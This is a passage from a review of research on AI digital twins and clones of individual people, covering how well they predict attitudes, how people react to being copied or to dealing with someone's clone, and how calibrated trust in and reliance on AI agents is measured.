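Twins can do much better when the new questions are close to the old ones. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested their twins on 183 questions held back from the German household survey. The twins' best accuracy was 78.8%, only four points above the funhouse-mirrors figure, but their best correlation was 0.590, about three times as high.

The questions probably explain much of the difference. The German survey covers jobs, family life, household equipment and how people spend their time, and one answer often helps predict another. Park and colleagues describe how a model can infer that a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A model can't infer someone's views on hiring algorithms from their household equipment in the same way.

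Park and colleagues have also revised their study, using a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and twins that combine the interviews with survey answers. These twins matched 72.8% of participants' answers on the General Social Survey, while participants matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3%.

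They then looked for the distortions that Peng and colleagues had reported. Twins given only demographic facts showed the same lack of individuation, agreeing with a generic model 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. When the prompt included interviews and surveys, the twins agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73%. These twins were also slightly closer to the person than to the demographic stereotype.

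So the worst funhouse-mirrors results don't hold for every twin. But hyper-rationality didn't improve at all, and in the economic games none of the prompted twins predicted people's choices better than the average choice did, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a twin to make decisions. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture how people see themselves and what they value, but not what they do when money or reputation is at stake.

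### The part of a person that twins miss

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separates what a model gets right about people in general from what it gets right about one person. The researchers used four public datasets, including Twin-2K-500 and the funhouse-mirrors studies. For each question, they subtracted the average human answer from both the person's answer and the model's prediction. If the average person rates marzipan 5 out of 7 and Ruth rates it 2, she is three points below average, and a good twin of Ruth should also rate it well below average.

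The twins captured little of how people differed from the average. Their predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of that variation, depending on the dataset. For the funhouse-mirrors studies the figure was 4.4%, roughly the square of a 0.2 correlation. The figure fell almost to zero when the researchers matched each person with somebody else's twin, which shows that the twins did contain some information about their owners.

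Ahn and colleagues found that predicting the average of the other participants' answers for each person was more accurate than using language models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. On the Twin-2K-500 questions, the average answer reached 92.6% of the participants' own consistency, and the twins reached 89.0%. The comparison slightly favors the average, which can't be calculated until other people have answered the question. Still, it means that a twin can reach close to 90% of participants' own consistency with very little information about the person it copies.

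People's inconsistency explains only part of the twins' inaccuracy. Ahn and colleagues could check this because the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered some questions twice. About 61% of the variation in how people differed from the average was stable between the two occasions. Very little of this stable variation came from general habits, such as giving high ratings to everything. Most of it was specific to the question, as when someone who likes nearly every dessert can't stand marzipan. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it.

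The twins captured 13.4 percentage points of the variation between people on ten questions about government policy, but only 0.4 on 29 other questions, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable. The prompts included each person's party and ideology, which would help with policy and little else. But Ahn and colleagues say they can't tell whether the prompts lacked the right information or the model failed to use it. A simple statistical model that had the same records, and had also trained on other participants' answers, captured two to three times as much of the variation, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

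Fine-tuning made the twins worse copies in both datasets where it could be tested. In the funhouse-mirrors data, it increased the variation in the twins' answers until they varied almost as much as people's do. But the twins differed from one another in the wrong ways, and they captured less than half as much of the question-specific variation as before.

Park and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. A smaller model trained on participants' responses reached 75.2% on the General Social Survey, higher than Claude Opus 5.5. Fine-tuning probably helped because the model had already seen other people answer the same questions. In another dataset that Ahn and colleagues examined, a fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variation between people in studies it had trained on, but only 0.7% in new studies. A company that asks all its customers the same questions every year might therefore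 benefit from fine-tuning, but it would do little for Ruth, who wants to know about a job offer that nobody else has received.

### Twins in conversation

Questionnaires are a narrow test for a system that might talk to people on its owner's behalf. In November 2026, two teams reported testing digital twins in conversation.

In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) used recordings of video calls in which two strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. They chose 355 calls between 710 different people and built an AI twin of each person from that person's other calls. Each twin's prompt contained the person's age, sex, education and personality scores, along with three excerpts of their speech. Each pair of twins then held four conversations and rated each other after each one.

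These ratings predicted how much the real people had liked each other, with a correlation of 0.277. When the same model read a transcript of the real call, the correlation was 0.321, so the simulated meetings kept most of what the model could learn from the real ones. The prediction failed when the researchers swapped in a conversation between a different pair of twins, which shows that it depended on the conversation. Both correlations are modest. A simple statistical model using questionnaires and each person's past ratings of other partners did slightly better than either, at 0.330, although the twins' conversations contained some information it lacked.

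Predicting whether two people will get on is different from judging a new acquaintance as one of them would. When Ye and colleagues checked which of the two people had liked the other more, the twins were right in only 53% to 54% of pairs, which is close to chance. The twins also gave lower ratings, averaging about 4.4 where people averaged 6.0. Telling a twin how generously its owner had rated earlier partners fixed the average, but the twin then stuck to that number instead of weighing it against the conversation. Leaving the final judgement to a small statistical model worked better. The model had learned from other real calls how to combine the twin's impressions with its owner's past ratings.

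The researchers also thought twins might predict better if they talked more like their owners, so they trained some of them to do so, but this made them worse. The fine-tuned twins repeated whole sentences in about 70% of their conversations, which the real speakers never did.

Even the good result may not carry over to other kinds of meeting. In a pilot with negotiations, the simulated conversations predicted liking with a correlation of only 0.159, compared with 0.523 for transcripts of the real negotiations. Small talk between strangers is probably easier to simulate than a negotiation, where each person wants something from the other.

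Wellyanto and colleagues tested whether friends could tell a person from his digital twin. In their Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats by text with two hidden players. One is the target, whom the interrogator knows, and the other is an impersonator. The three spend up to ten minutes on a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules forbid unrelated personal questions.

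The AI twin imitated the lead author, and 20 of his friends and colleagues took part without knowing that an AI was involved. The interrogator picked the twin in seven of ten rounds against a friend pretending to be the author, and picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds against the twin. Neither result is distinguishable from chance. With one AI twin and so few rounds, the experiment can't show whether the twin was better than a friend's impression, or whether it was worse than the author himself or just as good.

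The game is hard even without an AI. When ten groups of three friends played it among themselves, interrogators found the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is also consistent with guessing. If a friend fails to spot the twin, it may be because ten minutes on the subject of a stranded elephant don't reveal much about anyone. In the rounds against his twin, the author also played two games at once.

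The friends' comments are more useful than the scores. Several thought the twin overdid the author's style, with too many emojis, and one noticed that "Yo bruh" came up three times in messages with the same format. Another friend called the other player incompetent and became suspicious when the player didn't argue, because the author would have. A third recognised the real author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The twin saw the same exchange but did not engage with it. Wellyanto and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is now several generations old, and they admit that their prompt may have discouraged disagreement by telling the model to stay on topic. A twin built on a newer model might well avoid these mistakes.

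### What a twin can stand in for

A large set of twins can roughly estimate a group's average answers, which might be enough to try out a questionnaire before paying anyone to fill it in. But Peng and colleagues calculated that their twins' average was about as far from the true one as the average from a survey of ten people would be. Surveying ten people is inexpensive, and their errors wouldn't all lean towards trusting technology.

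Twins can also help to sort people, as long as mistakes do little harm. A shop could use them to decide which customers to tell first about a new product. A correlation of 0.2 is far too weak for deciding who gets a loan or a job, especially since the twins of poorer and less educated people tend to be less accurate.

The same caution applies to using twins to match people. Ye and colleagues recommend treating a twin's opinion of a stranger as a hint to check by meeting the person, and their results don't justify relying on it more than that. Ruth might let her twin chat with the twins of ten possible business partners and then have coffee with the three most promising. She shouldn't let it permanently reject the other seven, because it can't yet tell whom she would like.

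A twin predicts one person's choices most reliably when the answer follows from something the person has already said, but then it is usually safer to look up what they said. If Ruth has sent emails refusing three Sunday weddings, her agent can show them to her before it drafts a reply, so she can judge whether they apply. If she wants to know whether she would enjoy running a restaurant, which she has never done or written about, her twin's answer will mostly reflect what people in general would say, in a good imitation of her voice.

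## How do people react to AI copies of themselves and of others?

Even if a twin predicted every answer correctly, its owner might find it creepy, and the owner's friends might feel insulted to be talking to it. Researchers have studied these reactions mostly by asking people to imagine twins, so there is better evidence about what people expect than about what happens when they use one.

### The fear of being replaced

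Many of the worries in this field go back to *Speculating on Risks of AI Clones to Selfhood and Relationships*, a 2023 interview study in which Lee and colleagues presented 20 people of various ages and backgrounds with eight imagined scenarios involving AI clones. Dongwook Yoon, one of the researchers, described the results in The Conversation's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks*. Participants feared both the clone itself and what others might do with it, such as using it to replace them. The researchers called this doppelgänger-phobia. Participants also feared identity fragmentation, meaning that copying what made them unique would disturb their sense of being one coherent person.

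They also worried that a clone of someone they knew might misrepresent that person, or that someone might grow so attached to the clone that their relationship with the real person changed. If Ruth's sister started asking Ruth's AI twin for advice because it always answered at once, the sisters might talk less, and her sister would come to believe things about Ruth that the twin had got wrong.

Those were reactions to stories, and people who have interacted with copies of themselves give more mixed reports. In *Creating text-based AI clones of myself*, 12 people spent a week building and talking to their own clones. At first they wanted the clones to perform particular roles, but they came to use them more to explore who they themselves were, and unexpected answers led them to question their identity. A week is too short to tell whether this questioning was the beginning of the fragmentation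 that Lee's participants feared or ordinary self-reflection, like that prompted by rereading old letters.

*Mirroring the Past* (2026) describes people who learned history with an "ancestral" digital version of themselves. One felt more confident about learning the material after seeing a digital self that had already mastered it. Another found it weird to see "a familiar yet strange me doing things I have never done".

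### Clones on social media

In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) studied what people think of a clone that deals with others on its owner's behalf. They drew up eight ideas and discussed them with 14 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn. The ideas included a clone that likes and comments on friends' posts, one that turns down invitations, and one that chats with visitors to its owner's profile. Six of the 14 then each recruited three friends and provided 100 of their own messages, which the researchers used to make a chatbot with GPT-4. The friends talked to the chatbot for five minutes, knowing what it was, and the six owners later read the logs.

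Ten of the 14 owners liked the idea of handing over some of the work of keeping up with people, and one wanted to support friends without constantly scrolling. The owners would give up control over likes and short replies for this convenience. They were more reluctant to let a clone post about a subject they didn't know, because they couldn't judge whether they agreed with what it published in their name.

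Friends were less enthusiastic. Several said they would be displeased if a clone handled its owner's side of the friendship, because they would still be making an effort and the owner wouldn't. Most owners wanted their own clone to show them only in a good light, but when they imagined talking to somebody else's clone, they wanted to see what the person was really like.

People also behave differently with different people. Ruth may swear cheerfully with her fish supplier but never with a bride's mother. Participants worried that a clone would miss such distinctions and talk to a new colleague as it would to a childhood friend.

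Liu and colleagues explain this with a theory that divides identity into layers, including how people see themselves, how they act in front of others, and who they are in each relationship. A clone trained on messages mostly copies how someone acts. If its behaviour clashes with another layer, this creates an "identity gap" that people feel pressure to close. Some participants expected to close it by becoming more like their clone, because it had manners worth learning or because friends would expect the same smooth conversation from them in person. The study's abstract describes this as something users tend to do, but it is only participants' prediction about themselves, as nobody had a clone for long enough to find out.

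The short chats did show how a clone can mislead. One friend asked a clone to name the worst film it had watched, and it named *The Room*, a popular answer online. The friend knew the owner had never seen it, but a stranger would have had no reason to doubt the answer. Several participants said a clone would influence them more if they didn't already know its owner.

All the owners said they would take responsibility if their clone caused trouble, and most would contact the other person directly. Friends said they would probably let small mistakes pass, especially with people they weren't close to. If Ruth's twin told a customer something silly, Ruth might be willing to apologise but never find out it had happened.

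### Talking to a copy of oneself

Shirvani and colleagues built chatbots for mental health support that avoid some of these problems, because each one talks only to the person it imitates. They tested the chatbots on 180 people with mild mental health concerns, randomly assigning 60 to each of the two kinds of clone, which both played the participant's future self, and 60 to a chatbot that played a counsellor called Sam. Participants talked to their chatbot for about ten minutes and answered questions about how engaged they had felt.

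The study reports that the clones were more engaging than Sam, but this holds only for participants who found their clone believable. Of the 120 people with a clone, 64 rated its believability at 3 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged about 25 on the main engagement questionnaire, compared with 23.4 for people who talked to Sam. The average for everyone with a clone was 22.4, so those who rated it below 3 must have averaged about 19. The full clone and Sam groups did not differ significantly.

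Comparing the believers with everyone who talked to Sam isn't a fair test, because some people in Sam's group would probably have been sceptical of any chatbot and the researchers couldn't exclude them. The better conclusion is that a self-clone suits some people and puts others off. The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone's mental health improved.

The results don't seem to depend on novelty. Ten weeks later, 66 of the people with clones came back for another conversation, and their engagement had barely changed. Their original scores had been close to the average, so it wasn't just the enthusiasts who returned.

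Some participants stopped believing in their clone when it knew nothing about their career plans or relationships. Others thought it was too kind or wise to be them. One wrote, "I find it difficult to believe that I could be that person." This is a problem for the approach, because people who are hard on themselves might benefit most from a kinder inner voice but also have the most trouble accepting it as their own. Resemblance also mattered in *Rewriting the Self* (2026), where an AI reworded people's thoughts to help them see a situation differently. Users treated the AI as a mirror, another self or a separate social being, depending on how much the new version resembled them.

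Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 mental health professionals and six potential users for *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being*. A prominent worry was that greater accuracy could make a clone more harmful, because a faithful copy of someone with a very low opinion of themselves would confirm that opinion and help send them into a downward spiral. An overly positive clone might never challenge its user. The professionals also worried that users would withdraw from real people, or that a conversation would bring up a trauma when nobody was there to help.

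The people interviewed asked for safeguards much like those in therapy. Before starting, users should learn what the clone can't do and plan what to do if they become distressed. The clone should be able to break out of a negative loop. It should offer suggestions but leave decisions to the user, so that people don't attribute their own choices to it. For everyday problems, a professional might only need to review transcripts, but several interviewees wanted closer involvement for anything as serious as trauma. The researchers add that users should have a simple way to wipe their clone. These precautions are sensible, but they draw on experience with therapy and other chatbots, because self-clones were probably new to most interviewees.

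### Owning what an AI writes

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) examined how people feel about text that an AI writes in their name. In two studies, 30 and 96 participants used GPT-3 to write postcards. Participants generally didn't feel that they owned the AI's text, but they often didn't credit the AI for it either.

Tailoring the text to the participant made no difference to this effect, but having more influence over the text increased people's sense of ownership. This suggests that a draft won't feel like Ruth's own merely because it sounds like her, but it may if she rewrites half of it.

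The participants didn't treat the AI especially unfairly. They were more likely to say a text belonged to its ghostwriter when they thought the ghostwriter was human, so the gap between who owned the text and whose name went on it was even larger for human ghostwriters. They also gave similar reasons for not crediting human and AI ghostwriters. However, it matters little who wrote a postcard, and people may have grown more used to AI writing since GPT-3.

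*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) reviews research showing that people who use AI writing tools find them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships. But formal messages can carry more responsibility. A teacher who sends parents an AI-written message about their child speaks for the school and must answer for the assessment in it.

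### Getting a message from someone's AI

Disclosing help from an AI does harm people's reputations. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the disclosure makes the sender look cold or just makes the message less informative. In the first of two studies, 119 participants imagined that they and a friend, John, had planned a neighbourhood event that went badly. Each participant then read a message in which John either apologised or blamed them. Half the participants also saw a label saying that AI had helped to write parts of the message. ChatGPT had written all the messages, and the wording was the same with and without the label.

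Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and then how likely a cold person would be. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two. Ratings of 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one give a score of 0.8, so the message is good evidence that John is warm. Equal ratings give 0.5, meaning the message is not evidence either way.

The AI label made an apology weaker evidence of warmth and blame weaker evidence of coldness. In the second study, it made people who thanked or apologised seem less warm, but not people who bragged or blamed. So if Ruth drops a wedding cake and sends an AI-labelled apology, the couple learn less about whether she is sorry, but they needn't conclude that she is cold.

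The label studies used imaginary messages from an imaginary friend, and people may be more generous in real relationships. Most people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) saw it as a sign of effort when someone asked an AI how to communicate with them. One nearly cried when she discovered her mother had done so. A few thought it was insincere, although everyone interviewed had asked AI for such advice themselves. Asking an AI how to talk to someone also takes more thought than having it write the message, which may explain much of the difference from those studies.

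People can think less of an answer because they suspect an AI wrote it, even when they are wrong. Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024), in *The Wade Test*, asked employees of a firm to tell their chief executive's answers from those of an AI trained on the executive's past communications. Employees correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time, and rated answers as less helpful if they believed an AI had written them, regardless of who actually had. They may have simply guessed "AI" whenever an answer seemed poor. But in a second study, the researchers labelled the answers themselves, using public statements by chief executives and AI imitations of them, and people still gave lower ratings to answers labelled as AI.

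Managers seem to anticipate this reaction. Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) found that leaders were reluctant to let AI communicate with employees for them, mainly because leaders are expected to show care. They were more reluctant about sensitive issues than operational ones. Their reluctance was specific to AI and didn't extend to delegating communication in general.

Liu and colleagues found that people almost always wanted to know when they were dealing with someone's AI clone, and they reacted worst to a clone that secretly turned down invitations for its owner. Owners were less eager to disclose that they were using one. Most participants thought disclosure should depend on the case, which would leave the decision to owners.

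### Sending a clone to a meeting

A clone in a meeting has to respond to people as they talk, so its owner can't check each remark beforehand. *Dittos* (Leong, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested such clones at a large technology company. A Ditto looks and sounds like an absent colleague and has information about that person. Ten teams, with 39 people in total, held meetings with a Ditto and with another agent that didn't resemble the colleague. The Dittos showed promise in making people feel that the colleague was present, gaining their trust and helping them make decisions.

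This was a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a person secretly does some of the work that participants attribute to the machine. It therefore shows how people react to a stand-in more than how well an AI would do the job. It also doesn't show whether the extra trust was deserved, since a familiar face doesn't make an agent's answers more accurate. *IRL Dittos* (2025) lists people's hesitation to challenge an AI's decisions among the problems with such systems, and that hesitation could be harmful if the AI has the boss's face.

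In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), 23 managers and workers wrote and discussed stories about managers' clones. One manager thought that people would take a clone more seriously than an assistant because it was "your leader's clone, not another person who might distort information". This confidence is misplaced, because digital twins often misjudge their owners' opinions. Another manager worried that a team might act on a clone's instructions and the real boss might then reverse them.

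Most of the suggestions involved trusting clones only partly. Participants would let a clone approve invoices or repeat a standard announcement, but some wanted the real manager to appear when the stakes were high. One manager imagined setting limits in advance so that her clone could say whether she was happy with certain decisions and alert her to any that needed her authority. One worker liked clones because he could leave one talking in the background, as he might with a video call when his camera and microphone were off.

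### Friends whose messages train a twin

Ruth can agree to have a twin, but the people who have written to her haven't agreed to be part of it. The twin in the Personal Imitation Game, for example, used an archive that included what its owner's friends had written to him. *Digital Doppelgangers* (2025) warns that developers often build clones from large personal datasets without explicit authorisation. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) counts detailed biographical archives among the most identifying data. Both papers mainly discuss the person who is copied, but an archive of someone's messages can also identify their friends.

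Suppose a customer once emailed Ruth to order a cake for a divorce party and mentioned that her husband didn't know about the divorce yet. The customer expected Ruth to read the email and perhaps keep it, but didn't expect it to end up in the prompt of a chatbot that her husband might use.

Ruth could reply that nobody needs permission to remember what a friend told them, or to learn from it. This is a good defence of a twin that only Ruth uses, as long as the company running it keeps the data private, but not of one that talks to other people, because it may not know, as Ruth does, which things people told her in confidence. Removing everyone else's messages would help, but Ruth's own replies, such as "I'm so glad you're finally leaving him", can also give secrets away.

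Studies of clones have mostly questioned the people who are copied and the people who talk to the clones, so there is little evidence about what people would accept when their messages to someone are used to train that person's clone. Until there is more, Ruth should at least leave conversations she wouldn't repeat herself out of the training data, and ask close friends before she lets a clone trained on their messages talk to anyone else.

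### Twins of the dead

An AI twin can outlive its owner, who can then no longer correct it or withdraw consent. When researchers asked people about leaving behind an AI agent of themselves, the answers suggested that the agent should stay consistent with who the person had been and support the living without intruding on them.

The main argument for such "griefbots" is that they may comfort people who already talk to the dead at gravesides or in letters. Therapists sometimes use similar methods, such as having a client talk to an empty chair as if someone were sitting in it. A clinician interviewed by Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues said that even a written dialogue with an imagined figure can bring closure.

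The main argument against AI copies of the dead is that, unlike an empty chair a mourner might talk to, they answer in the dead person's voice. *Identity from the Outside* points out that a system designed to be as faithful as possible to a dead person is also designed "to be hard to disbelieve", which may not be good for someone trying to accept a death. The paper concludes only that default settings must not make the choice for the mourner, not that nobody should use such a system.

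## What is calibrated trust, and how is it measured?

People may trust a convincing digital copy more than it deserves, or trust a good agent too little because they dislike AI. Psychologists studied both mistakes long before language models existed, in people who supervised autopilots and factory machinery. AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary, including the term "calibrated trust". Measuring it is hard because researchers have to establish what people thought, what they did, and whether the system was right.

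### From autopilots to AI

In 1987, Bonnie Muir applied the idea of calibration to people's trust in machines. An engineer calibrates a thermometer so that its readings match the real temperature. People can likewise try to match their trust to what a machine can do, which may mean trusting it less.

Muir and Neville Moray later had people run a simulated industrial process in which they could leave a job to the automation or do it by hand. As they reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), people used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted. The more people trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Monitoring less saves effort if the machine is reliable, but it means that people who trust a machine too much are the least likely to notice its mistakes.

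Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and the rejection of useful automation "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

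Lee and See also defined trust as an attitude, and most AI researchers now use their definition. They distinguished trust from reliance because reliance also depends on other things. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

A person can deserve trust in one respect but not in another. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) identified three grounds for trusting someone: ability, integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts) and benevolence (wishing the truster well). Lee and See matched these with what people can know about a machine: how well it performs, how it works, and why its designers built it.

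Ruth's agent may have plenty of ability to find cheap flour. It would show integrity by keeping to rules she accepts, such as never ordering from a mill she has dropped. Its benevolence is in doubt if the company behind it earns commission from one of the mills. Months of good bargains would be strong evidence of the agent's ability but weak evidence about the company's motives, because the company's interests may not yet have conflicted with hers.

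### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguished several ways in which trust can fail to match what a system can do.

**Calibration** is the overall match between a person's trust in an agent and the agent's reliability. If Ruth's agent gets 90 orders in 100 right, she overtrusts it when she expects 99 and undertrusts it when she expects 70.

**Resolution** is how finely a person's trust separates better systems from worse ones. Suppose Ruth tries two agents. One gets 99% of orders right and the other gets 70% right, and she rates their trustworthiness at nine and eight out of ten. She ranks them correctly, but her trust has low resolution because it differs only slightly between two agents of very different quality.

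**Functional specificity** is how far a person's trust distinguishes between the different things a system does. An agent might read invoices perfectly but be hopeless at scaling a recipe from 12 guests to 200. If Ruth trusts it equally with both, her trust is too general. Muir and Moray found a failure of this kind in their simulated plant, where distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components.

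**Temporal specificity** is how closely trust follows changes over time or between situations. Helldin and colleagues put people in a driving simulator with an automated car that was less reliable in snow. A driver who trusted the car as much in a snowstorm as on a clear day would lack temporal specificity. So would Ruth if she trusted her agent as much as before in the week after its provider replaced the underlying model.

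Trust can be right on average without helping a person choose between agents. If Ruth used ten agents whose accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% and averaged 80%, she could expect 80% from each and be right on average. But she would overtrust the worst agents and undertrust the best.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers would say that none of this is about trust. In "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), Annette Baier argued that trusting people means depending on their good will, and not only on their habits. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could tell the time by him. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had relied on his routine and not on his good will.

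In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), Russell Hardin instead argued that people trust someone when they think that person has a reason to take their interests seriously, usually a wish to continue the relationship. Hardin tells a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which a lieutenant colonel secretly lends army money to a merchant, Trifonov, who always returns it with interest. When the colonel is about to lose his command, Trifonov no longer has anything to gain from being honest with him, so he keeps the last loan and denies that he ever received any money.

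A kitchen scale has no good will and no interest in keeping its owner happy, so on either account people can rely on it but not trust it. The same is true of Ruth's agent, unless it has attitudes or interests, which philosophers dispute. But the company that runs the agent has an interest in keeping her subscription, so she could trust the company in Hardin's sense. His account also suggests that she should stop trusting it if it decides to close the service or begins to earn more from her suppliers than from her, because it would then have less reason to look after her.

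People don't always respect the philosophers' distinction. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) note in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* that users often treat automated systems as if they had intentions, which makes it possible to feel betrayed by one. Feeling betrayed shows how a user thought of the system, but not that the system ever meant well. Lee and See's definition applies whether or not users think a system has good will, since they can expect it to help in either case. It is also more useful for experiments, because researchers can check whether the system helps.

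### When is a check worth making?

Suppose Ruth correctly believes that her agent gets one order in 20 wrong. Her trust is calibrated, but she still has to decide whether to check its orders. That decision depends on how much a mistake would cost and how much work it takes to check.

Call the probability of an error q, the cost of an error L, and the cost of a check that would catch it c. If Ruth never checks, she loses L in a fraction q of cases, so her average loss per order is qL. If she always checks, she pays c every time and loses nothing to errors. She should therefore check when

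qL > c

Suppose the chance of a mistake, q, is 0.05, and a check takes two minutes of Ruth's time, which she values at $2 (c). If a mistake in a flour order would cost her $20, the average loss without a check is $1, so she should let the order go through. If a mistake in a wedding order would cost $2,000, the average loss is $100, so she should spend the $2. Checking and not checking cost the same on average when the loss from a mistake, L, equals c/q, which here is $40.

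So partial trust isn't half-hearted or inconsistent. Ruth can let her agent buy flour alone and still read every wedding order, while having the same opinion of the agent in both cases.

One of the calculation's least realistic assumptions is that a check catches every error. If it catches only a share d of them, Ruth should check when dqL exceeds c. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which one group of people monitoring automation caught 53.4% of its failures and another caught 18.7%, even though the first group had scored higher on a scale of complacency about automation. The loss at which a check pays for itself rises from $40 to about $75 at the first group's rate and $214 at the second's. A $2,000 wedding order would still be worth checking at the lower rate, but missed errors would cost an average of about $81 an order, so Ruth might do better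 to place the order herself.

Ruth also needs the right q for each kind of order. An agent that errs in 5% of orders overall might err in 1% of repeat orders and 20% of orders from a new price list. If she relied on the average, she would check the wrong ones. A fraudster who writes to her agent about a bargain oven will choose the wording most likely to fool it and aim for an expensive mistake, so the agent's average record with honest suppliers is an even poorer guide to that risk.

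Average loss is also the wrong measure when a single loss would be ruinous. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a $100,000 business is an average loss of $10, but the owner might sensibly pay much more than that to avoid it, just as people pay more for house insurance than they expect to get back.

Checking also gives Ruth information about q, a benefit the formula leaves out. If she never looks at a flour order, she won't find out if the agent has got worse at buying flour. It is therefore worth checking one occasionally, even though the formula doesn't justify checking any single order.

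### Asking people about their trust

The simplest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" from 1 to 7. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 studies of trust calibration and found 16 that used one established questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale. Others used various scales, and some asked a single question that the researchers had written for that study.

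Many of these questionnaires ask about performance, process and purpose, but few researchers analyse the answers on each separately. Ruth might be sure that her agent is competent but deeply suspicious of the company behind it, and get the same middling score as someone with no strong opinion about either.

People's questionnaire answers also predict their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed an AI's recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation.

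Calibration also depends on how good the system is, so Wischnewski and colleagues excluded studies that tried to change people's trust in a system without comparing that trust with what the system could do. They noticed that many of the medical papers they excluded aimed to increase trust regardless of whether it was warranted.

In the studies that remained, researchers most often gave people systems of different quality and tested whether they trusted the better ones more. Chen and colleagues, for example, used systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. This method mainly tests resolution, because people can rank the systems correctly and still overtrust them all. Some researchers instead calculated the correlation between trust and reliability, but a high correlation doesn't rule out overtrust either. People whose trust changes a lot with a system's reliability may also be overreacting.

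Eighteen papers compared what people did with what they should have done. In one, Jensen and colleagues asked people to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, which they could inspect themselves or leave to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for both speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images it was best to delegate. Delegating more than that, such as 18, could then count as overtrust, and delegating fewer, such as 10, as undertrust. This method comes closest to measuring calibration, but it treats behaviour as evidence of trust, and someone may delegate too many images just to save work.

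### What people do with advice

Many researchers study reliance directly instead of measuring trust as an attitude. They can count how often people's final answers match the AI's, but this is weak evidence of reliance because people might have given the same answers anyway. In most recent experiments, people therefore answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. Researchers can then count how often people switch, though whether switching was wise depends on who was right.

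Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that take this into account. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

The ratios leave out questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because when someone keeps an answer that the AI has confirmed, nobody can tell whether they are relying on the AI or on their own judgement.

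Suppose Omar answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help, and keeps his answer whenever the AI agrees with him.

| Who was right at first | Questions | Omar's right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | 24 |
| Only Omar | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

Omar's relative AI reliance is 24 out of 30, or 0.8, and his relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. He would have got 60 right alone, so the advice helped him a lot. But the AI got 80 right, so he would have done slightly better by copying it every time. If he had always known which of them to believe, he would have got 90.

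He got 12 fewer answers right than that ideal, six because he ignored good advice and six because he followed bad advice. Counting his switches wouldn't reveal either problem, because he switched 30 times, exactly as often as he should have.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Among participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was about 0.30 and relative self-reliance about 0.72. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise bad advice, because participants kept about 72% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. But they also kept about 70% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Since the two rates are almost equal, this looks more like a general reluctance to change answers than an ability to tell good advice from bad.

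The same experiment shows why final accuracy can be a misleading measure. The AI classified about 86% of reviews correctly, but the researchers chose eight that it got right and eight that it got wrong so that they could study both kinds of advice. Among participants who received no explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. We can infer little from this about how they would have done with a normal mix of reviews, in which the advice would usually have been correct.

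A single score that combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people corrected 40.0% of the AI's wrong answers without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the researchers found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If the AI is usually right, the combined score can rise simply because people follow it more often.

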